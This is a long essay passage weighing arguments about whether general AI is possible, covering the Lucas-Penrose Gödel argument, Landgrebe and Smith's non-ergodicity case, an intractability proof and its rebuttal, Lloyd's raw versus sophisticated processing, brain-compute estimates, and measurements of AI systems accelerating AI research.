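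Chalmers acknowledges that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010, and that many of the failed predictions had seemed reasonable at the time. He quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who said that a year in artificial intelligence was enough to make one believe in God. Chalmers thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms rather than building faster hardware.

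### Gödel's theorem

Some critics accept that the brain is physical but deny that any computer could do what it does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known argument of this kind in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. The argument uses a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a computer could check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

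Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes enough arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G. But that is exactly what G states, so G is true. The argument against machines then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a person's mathematical ability is the same as that of some consistent formal system F.
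2. F cannot prove its statement G.
3. The person can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The same reasoning applies to every formal system, and any computer program that proves theorems proves the same ones as some formal system. Lucas and Penrose conclude that no such program could match a human mathematician.

The trouble is in the third step, because to see that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that as well. Another of Gödel's theorems shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. But it is doubtful that people can establish the consistency of a system that captures everything they can prove. Such a system would be extremely complicated, and nobody has written it down.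 Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) includes among the standard replies that people also make mistakes. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege spent years constructing a foundation for arithmetic and didn't notice that it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him in 1902.

Defenders of the argument may answer that a person who trusts F can add its consistency as a new axiom, and so go beyond F. But a computer can also add that axiom, then add the consistency of the resulting stronger system, and so on, and a single program can list everything that the growing series proves. *Against Professional Philosophy* therefore points out that Lucas and Penrose must also assume that human insight legitimately goes beyond every such program, which is very close to what they set out to prove.

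*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) uses related results to describe limits on large language models. It accepts the objection that people are finite too and must therefore have the same limit, and states that the limit applies to all finite formal systems, including human mathematical reasoning if one models it as such a system.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the consequences for general AI would be small. Simon observes that people might be able to recognise a truth that no program can prove, while everything else they do to get by in the world is computable. Very few tasks involve recognising the Gödel statement of one's own mind, and AI systems can already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Chalmers adds that general AI doesn't have to be a computer program. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm reproduces, but he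 accepts that these processes are mechanical. Engineers could therefore try to build a device that uses them.

Chalmers gives a similar reply to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued in 1972 that people do not think by applying rules to symbols. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units. Most leading AI models are now networks of this general sort, so his objection applies mainly to older methods.

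### Landgrebe and Smith's case

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have made one of the most sustained recent attempts to show that general AI is impossible, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). They do not appeal to a soul or to Gödel's theorem, and they describe themselves as strict materialists. Their October 2026 paper restates the argument and answers its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

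1. A computer can only execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Therefore no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. A car engine has many parts but behaves predictably, and they would call it a "logic system". In a complex system, the parts and the boundary change, outside energy keeps the system from settling down, and tiny differences at the start can lead to huge differences later. Landgrebe and Smith base the formal part of their argument on the property of *non-ergodicity*.

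A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith explain the opposite with a gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's whole wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average growth factor over all players is:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

So average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round, that is a factor of the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

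The two averages soon differ greatly. If every player starts with £100 and plays a hundred rounds, the expected wealth is more than £13,000. A player with fifty wins and fifty losses ends with 52 pence, and only about one player in seven finishes ahead. A few enormous fortunes account for the high average, so the average over all players is a very poor guide to what is likely to happen to any one of them.

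Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning faces a similar problem. Training reduces a model's average error on n examples:

average error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In this formula, f(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i, yᵢ is the correct output, and ℓ measures how far apart the two are. A low average error on these examples suggests a low error on future ones only if those come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a non-ergodic world keeps producing situations outside the old distribution, so good results in training and testing don't guarantee good results later.

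Some people appeal to the universal approximation theorem, according to which a neural network with one layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, if the layer is large enough. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that training may never find such a network, even though it exists. They add that the theorem applies only to a fixed function and a fixed range, whereas human situations keep changing.

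Non-ergodicity alone can't support Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion, because the gamble is non-ergodic and a few lines of arithmetic can model it. They accept this, but say that real complex systems, unlike the gamble, lack the recurrent patterns that a model needs. Some patterns do recur in human life, however, including grammar, gravity, the seasons and the way people behave in queues. A system that learns these will often do well in a situation that is new in other respects.

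The absence of a guarantee is also a much weaker finding than impossibility. Simon gives the example of spaceflight. The equations for three or more bodies attracting one another have no general closed-form solution, and the bodies' motion can be chaotic, yet approximations were good enough for NASA to land a spacecraft on an asteroid and bring samples back. Approximations are not good enough to forecast the weather a month ahead, but people can't forecast it that far ahead either.

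The main reason to suspect that the argument from a changing world proves too much is that brains also learn from a finite past and then have to act in a future that differs from it. Simon argues that if "coping" means performing as well as one would with an accurate model of every complex system nearby, people do not cope. If it means something less demanding, a computer might cope too, by using rules of thumb and approximations as people do. Landgrebe and Smith have disowned the "coping argument" that Simon attributes to them, but they still have to explain why the changing world defeats computers and not brains.

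They answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the brain does this. It also isn't clear that people are unprepared. An adult who deals well with an unfamiliar emergency has decades of experience with objects and other people, and a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution to learn from that experience. If a brain can respond well without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, then such a model isn't necessary, and a computer's lack of one doesn't show that it must fail.

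Landgrebe and Smith might answer that the missing model is a model of the brain, which engineers would need to build anything with its abilities. But engineers don't generally model a skill before training a neural network to perform it, and evolution produced the brain without a model of it.

Simon also objects to the book's argument that only logic systems can be modelled adequately on a computer. In the Game of Life, a program invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square of a grid is on or off, and a simple rule about its neighbours determines its next state. An ordinary computer can thus produce patterns so complicated that the only general way to find out what will happen is to run the program. Landgrebe and Smith have replied that such programs imitate only some aspects of a complex system's output. But general AI is a matter of ability, so imitating the right aspects would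 be enough.

Their paper also includes a more testable prediction, that machines will fail on text sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because language models regularly handle sentences that nobody had written before, and new proofs cannot have been in the training data. A more modest version is plausible. A model whose weights stop changing after training is at a disadvantage in a changing world, which helps explain why GPT-5's lack of long-term memory was such a serious gap. But engineers can work on this problem, and nothing in the mathematics shows that they will fail.

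Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, similarly argued that the book shows only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one. The 2026 paper comes close to his position, since it describes simulability in principle as compatible with people never obtaining the necessary models. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion that no machine will *ever* achieve general AI is therefore a forecast about what people will be able to discover, and it does not contradict Dennett's claim that strong AI is possible in principle.

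### A proof of intractability

Van Rooij and colleagues also dispute only the practical possibility. They grant that thinking may be a form of computation, so a machine could in principle do it. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and they offer a mathematical proof that nobody can feasibly create human-like cognition by training a system on data.

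A problem is *intractable* if the work of solving it grows so fast with the size of the input that no realistic amount of time or computing power is enough. Suppose a method needs twice as many steps for each extra bit of input. If it needs 1,024 steps for 10 bits, which is trivial for a computer, then for 300 bits, fewer than forty characters of ordinary text, it needs more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

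The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She has perfect data on human behaviour, at no cost, and she can use any learning method that exists or that anyone will ever invent. Each item in the data pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, and n is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. She must find a program A, no longer than K bits, that satisfies this condition:

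Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that people might show in situation s.
- The left-hand side is the probability that the program's response to a randomly drawn situation is one of the human ones.
- |B_s| / |B| is the probability of hitting a human response by guessing. If 5 behaviours out of 100 are human-like, it is 5%.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. It can be very small, but it can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

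Dr Ingenia needs only a small probability of finding such a program, again provided that it doesn't shrink too fast. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these easy conditions so that a proof of intractability would apply all the more to real engineers, who have worse data and higher ambitions.

The proof connects her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short and fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, in the usual sense that a fast method for it would also provide fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. The argument then takes four steps:

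1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves Dr Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the strings from the puzzle as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were human behaviours.
3. Run it several times and test the programs it produces on new strings.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since Hirahara's result rules that out, the learning method in the first step can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that may look impressive but will respond wrongly in exponentially many situations. They also conclude that nobody is entitled to call general AI inevitable.

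Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the second step. The supposed method only has to learn human behaviour, but the proof applies it to whatever labels the puzzle contains, which need not resemble anything people do. The labels could come from a cryptographic hash function, for example, whose input nobody can feasibly work out from its output. A method that was excellent at learning human behaviour might be useless at learning patterns of that kind. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves, so a learner can ignore most conceivable responses.

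The proof would work if the supposed method had to learn *every* pattern that a fast program can generate, but it would then show only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares the argument to calling one logic problem hard because some problems of the same type are hard.

He also shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to train and test image recognition. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, although computers have done so successfully since 2012. It would even show that no computer can learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below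 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make her job easier than a real engineer's in several respects, but having to learn arbitrary patterns makes it much harder. Anyone else's job therefore need not be as hard as hers.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a scrambled code, because people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since their working memory is small. If they write down the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier when the data include those steps, but the task may become unreasonable when the data omit them. For example, nobody could learn to predict the messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, and failing to do so would not show a lack of intelligence.

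A repaired proof would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for instance, look for the same small features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about all possible patterns does little to predict how well a learner with a suitable bias will do on the patterns that actually occur. Children observe a finite number of situations and what people do in them, and within about twenty years they behave like adults. If this is possible only because of how the human brain is built, then a suitable bias exists, and the open question is whether engineers can find one.

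The theorem is also about resembling people, which general AI doesn't require. Chess engines often win with moves that no person would consider. A system could likewise be good at law, chemistry and programming without behaving like a lawyer, a chemist or a programmer.

None of this proves that learning human behaviour is tractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved general AI inevitable. Majumdar's point about the mix of tasks counts against sweeping claims on either side. Similarly, the intractability proof fails because how hard something is to learn depends on which examples occur in the world.

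### Dennett's bridge

Dennett had a different reason for thinking that possibility in principle settles very little. He told the audience in Brooklyn that it is possible to build a bridge across the Atlantic, but that nobody will do it in a hundred years or a thousand, because it would cost too much and would be foolish. He thought that many imagined AI projects were like this, and that people should not attempt some of them because they would cause more problems than they solved. In Chalmers's terms, he was predicting that disinclination would be the defeater.

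He also thought the cost would be enormous. He guessed that Watson, after all the work put into it, amounted to less than one per cent of an intelligent, conscious AI.

The comparison with a bridge across the Atlantic suits the conscious artificial person Dennett had in mind, but it is less convincing for general ability. Nobody would pay for half a bridge, because it would be useless, but a system with half of a person's abilities can write software, translate documents and earn the money for the next version. Brockman's transcript of the same debate records that Chalmers doubted people would stop at tools when the commercial and military incentives to go further were so strong. Companies could reach general AI through a series of improvements that were each worth the price, even if nobody ever decided that the whole project was a good idea.

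## Raw processing power and sophisticated processing

A company working toward general AI through a series of improvements can buy more computing power or find better ways to use it. Seth Lloyd expected the better ways to come slowly. His essay in *Possible Minds* (chapter 1; also in *Slate*, dated 28 February 2019 on Brockman's website) distinguished raw information processing from sophisticated processing. He also forecast that computers would not suddenly surpass people, though the distinction may be sound even if that forecast is wrong.

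### Lloyd's argument

Lloyd was arguing against the "technological singularity", a time when technology improves so fast that people can no longer keep up. He credits the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who extrapolated in the 1950s from the exponential progress of his day. In the version that worried people in 2019, computers would help to design their own software, become better at designing it, and soon reach superhuman ability. Lloyd's case against this runs roughly as follows:

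1. Exponential growth comes to an end. An atomic explosion grows exponentially only until the fuel runs out, and the clock speed of computers had already stopped at a few gigahertz because the chips were starting to melt.
2. A computer that matches a brain in the number of bits it stores and flips does not thereby match the brain's organisation, which took natural selection millions of years.
3. Programs have often failed to improve while the hardware improved exponentially.
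4. Machines that learn do so slowly, from many examples and often with teachers.
5. Therefore computers will not rapidly raise themselves to superhuman ability.

Lloyd doesn't share Landgrebe and Smith's view that machines can never do what people do. He thought that a few more decades of progress in chips would probably let computers match brains in raw power, measured in bits and operations. The first premise therefore adds little to the argument, which depends on the next three.

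His support for those three is mostly anecdotal. He says he asked the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio whether computers would soon emulate the brain, and that Poggio answered "Not a chance". His example of a program that failed to improve is Microsoft Word, which he thinks was at its best in 1995 and has since been getting worse as features are added. He also writes that education is as hard and slow for computers as it is for teenagers.

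He also points to failed predictions. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. Yet in 1997, when the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the best room-cleaning robot was, according to Lloyd, a Roomba that got stuck under the couch. (The Roomba went on sale in 2002, which if anything strengthens his point.) But forecasters can also be too pessimistic. Lloyd admits that in his own work on quantum computers, some steps he had thought impossible turned out to be easy.

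In a talk published as *Quantum Monkeys* (2006), Lloyd predicted that computers would overtake the brain in bits flipped per second within a couple of decades, but he guessed that software one could reasonably call "useful and sophisticated" would take hundreds or thousands of years. Twenty years later, programs can write software and prove theorems.

### Counting a brain's operations

Raw processing power is how many elementary operations a machine performs each second and how many bits it stores, whatever it computes. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to work out how many operations a second would be enough to do everything a human brain can do. An operation here means adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two numbers. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods:

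- The mechanistic method estimates what it would take to model the brain's working parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is a constant of nature and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so 20 watts could pay for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

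A fourth method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, looks at how much information the brain's parts send one another.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which suggests that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second is enough. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create", and sees a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He calls these back-of-the-envelope figures and notes that neuroscientists have no consensus.

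Thirty years contain about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so on the central estimate a thirty-year-old's brain has performed:

10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 operations

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained most of its 2026 releases with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). A run just under that limit would be about a hundred times the brain's total. The ratio depends heavily on which estimate one picks:

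| Brain's operations per second | Over thirty years | A training run of 10^26 is |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000 times as large |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 times as large |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | the same size |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 10,000 times smaller |

If the central estimate is roughly right, a lack of processing power can't be the main reason AI systems still do some things worse than people, which supports Lloyd's second premise. The hardware of 2020 also supports it. Carlsmith lists the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17 operations a second, four hundred times his central figure for a brain, but nobody had a program that made Fugaku as intelligent as a person.

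But the ratio doesn't mean that a model has had a hundred lifetimes of education. Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run something as able as a brain once the software existed, not the computation needed to create that software. One image-recognition network he mentions needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Evolution has also shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, whereas a network typically starts with random weights. The count also excludes memory. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

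Performing a hundred times as many operations would not make a system a hundred times as intelligent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so a hundredfold increase adds twice that amount. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) objects that nobody has shown that intelligence lies on a scale with equal steps. The objection is fair, but it leaves open whether more computing makes models better at particular tasks, which is easier to check.

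### What counts as an operation

Lloyd returned to these numbers in *Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025), which instead counts "bio-ops", changes to molecules that have a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. For the brain, the estimate starts with about 10^11 neurons that each fire ten times a second, which makes 10^12 firings a second. Each neuron has about 1,000 synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other cells, so there are 10^15 synaptic events a second. Each synapse releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter each time the neuron fires, for a total of 10^19 molecules a second.

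Even a brain's raw processing power depends on what people choose to count. The last count gives a figure ten million times higher than the first for the same brain.

Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the cells of a whole human body perform 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops a second, about as many as the logical operations of all the world's digital computers. Most of this chemistry keeps cells alive and has nothing to do with thinking. Even a person who is asleep or in a coma outperforms any data centre by this measure, which illustrates Lloyd's distinction.

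Lloyd and Reilly estimate that life on Earth has performed 10^50 to 10^52 bio-ops, while the data used to train large language models amount to 10^14 or 10^15 bits. The "raw numbers", they write, suggest that it is perhaps too soon to expect AI to match the sophistication of a nervous system or of the machinery that repairs DNA. But this compares a number of operations with a quantity of data, which are different things. The conclusion also fits badly with the distinction between raw processing power and sophisticated processing, since a smaller number of operations doesn't show that a process is less sophisticated. And nearly all of those bio-ops went into keeping microbes and plants alive, so the total doesn't measure how much processing it took to produce intelligence.

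Their comparison of energy use also contains a mistake. They say American data centres consume about half a terawatt, ten times what Americans consume in food, but half a terawatt is about the average electricity consumption of the entire country. According to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report they cite, data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 20 gigawatts. At 100 watts each, 340 million Americans consume 34 gigawatts in food, which is more than the data centres used.

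### The same answer in fewer steps

Comparing different methods for the same task is a better way to make Lloyd's distinction exact. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices computes 10^8 entries, each requiring 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions. That is about 10^12 steps, or n^3 for n-by-n matrices.

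In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found that two 2-by-2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can apply his trick to blocks within blocks, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 and the work in this example to about 1.7 × 10^11 steps. Over the following decades, other mathematicians brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. It is 9/4. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that achieves this exponent, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For the two matrices above:

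10,000^(9/4) = 10^9

So the step count falls from a trillion to a billion. By this count, a computer using the method with the new exponent could match a computer a thousand times faster that used the schoolbook method.

The exponent leaves out a constant, however. The number of steps is closer to C × n^(9/4), where C depends on how much extra adding, copying and bookkeeping the method needs. The new method takes fewer steps only when C × n^(9/4) is less than n^3, so n must be greater than C^(4/3). For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, the gain is still a hundredfold if C is 10, but it disappears if C is 1,000. If C is a billion, the method helps only when each matrix has more than 10^24 entries, which is more than all the world's computers could store. Engineers didn't use the earlier record-breaking methods because their constants were so large. The new exponent therefore doesn't by itself show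 that any chip will multiply matrices faster.

Even so, the example shows that Lloyd's distinction is sound. Machines with equal raw power can differ enormously in what they accomplish, and we can't tell which has the better method by counting their operations. The proof also sets the kind of limit Lloyd had in mind, since better methods can reduce the constant but not the exponent.

### Whether programs failed to improve

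Lloyd's third premise has fared much worse. Microsoft Word is a poor guide to AI because its makers had little reason to make it use fewer operations, whereas AI developers spend fortunes on computing and gain a great deal from any saving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) placed the results of many different tests on one scale and estimated that a developer can reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the operations. At that rate, each operation achieves about 216 times as much after three years (6 × 6 × 6). Moore's law, the doubling of computer power roughly every two years, gives less than a threefold increase over the same period.

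Computing power has kept growing too, but less through smaller transistors than Lloyd might have expected. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This is partly because companies have bought many more chips. Lloyd is surely right that such growth must end, because ten more years at that rate would multiply the computing power sold each quarter nearly 10,000 times.

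Suppose, for a rough calculation, that the operations in a training run also grew 2.5-fold a year. Better methods would then account for ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln 2.5), or about 66%, of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar guess, that algorithmic progress makes up 60% or 80% of AI progress as a whole. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) likewise wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and can see figures unavailable to outsiders. However, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its experience may not be typical.

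Developers' own measurements show what better methods can do. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has a standard measure of error called *loss*:

loss = average of −ln(p)

A model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece of text that actually came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that the loss on one set of the company's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right continuation rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. Nobody could have predicted from those small changes that the last model would solve famous problems.

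Yet models with nearly the same loss can have very different abilities. Kaplan's published figures, which IT之家 summarised in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), put the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 at about 0.904 and that of o3 at 0.902. On the general ability index that Anthropic uses, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 further, with rewards for solving problems step by step. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4.5 was a larger model and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work after pretraining.

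So a larger model that predicted text better was less capable than a smaller one with better training. Lloyd could take this as more evidence for his distinction, but it counts against his premise that programs fail to improve. The extra ability also required a good deal of computing, both to reward the model for long solutions and to generate each long answer.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), took a different view of how programs improve in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, published in March 2019, two weeks after Lloyd's. He argued that seventy years of AI research had repeatedly shown that general methods that use growing computation eventually work best. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of chess, speech or vision into their programs, which helped until somebody beat those programs with large-scale search or learning. Deep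 Blue, for example, searched enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to reproduce how people understand chess.

Sutton and Lloyd disagree less than they seem to. Sutton's claim is about learning methods, not every program, and Word would still be Word on a machine a thousand times faster. A learning method has to exist before extra computation can help it. But if Sutton is right, the brain's intricacy is no reason to expect a long wait, because people don't have to design an equally intricate program themselves. As Carlsmith puts it in a note, training turns computation and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". Lloyd's second premise doesn't account for the way a good learning method can convert some raw power into sophistication.

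### Slow learners

Lloyd's fourth premise is partly true. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, trained on about 5 million games, according to Carlsmith. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) similarly asks how teenagers learn to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo, the driverless-car company. If one counts examples, Lloyd's comparison with teenagers was too favorable to computers.

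AlphaGo Zero, however, needed only about three days to play those games and surpass the earlier DeepMind program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It learned by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games to study. DeepMind published this in 2017, more than a year before Lloyd wrote that learning machines were becoming more like human pupils. A machine that learns slowly from each example can still progress quickly if it goes through examples fast enough.

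A developer can also copy a trained network onto thousands of computers in a short time, whereas every teenager has to learn algebra separately. And long training can produce a system that learns quickly. Pachocki notes that GPT-3, after its pretraining, could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request. Similarly, hundreds of millions of years of evolution produced brains that can learn a word after hearing it once or twice.

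François Chollet's definition of intelligence, as efficiency in learning new skills, rests on this difference between having a skill and acquiring one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone proves little, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and ways of training, his formula comes down to this:

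efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from anything the system has practised. Priors are the useful knowledge the system started with, and experience is the information it took in while learning. If two systems with priors of 10 reach the same standard on a task of difficulty 100, the one with 10 units of experience scores 5 and the one with 9,990 units scores 0.01. AlphaGo Zero would score badly on this measure, even though it plays Go better than any person.

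Chollet's formula has no term for operations per second, so it separates intelligence from raw power even more sharply than Lloyd does. It is as hard to apply as Legg and Hutter's, since nobody can calculate its quantities exactly. The result also depends on how one counts evolution's contribution. A newborn is very efficient if evolution's work is included in its priors at a modest value, but less so if the whole history of its species counts against it. The measure is a good way to tell whether a system could cope with a new job for which nobody has any data, but a system that learned inefficiently can still be extremely good at jobs for which there is plenty.

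Lloyd also used chess as an example of what machines could not do alone. He wrote that the world's best players were people working with computers, rather than either on their own. That had been true earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. But by 2019 the best engines were so strong that a human partner could add little. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines, nearly all games between leading players now end in draws.

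Lloyd's remark that robots couldn't tie their shoes held true for longer, but in 2024 Google DeepMind showed a pair of robot arms tying a shoelace. The arms had learned the task in the slow, supervised way Lloyd described, from thousands of demonstrations by people who operated them remotely.

### AI systems that do AI research

Lloyd's conclusion is about self-improvement, which developers have begun to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still decide which questions to pursue and which results to build on.

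In a follow-up report in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were good at monitoring training runs (79%) but much worse at starting them (35%) or writing the code that serves finished models to users (25%).

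Those rates may overstate the improvement. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, as Infobae notes in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Infobae also reports that the pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents still have poor research judgment and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

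Completing tasks is different from speeding up progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure AI's effect on progress at Anthropic. It found that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz describes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Readers can't fully check the result because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

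Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but disputes the cause. METR attributed 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more computing for experiments, because faster researchers have more ideas to test, and that allowing for this cuts the share due to AI to less than half. He uses a simple model from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

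progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Labour includes the work of both people and AI systems, and computing means the computing power they use for experiments. If labour doubles and computing stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The rate of progress doubles only if computing doubles as well. The exponents are uncertain, though Tadepalli says his main result doesn't depend on this particular formula.

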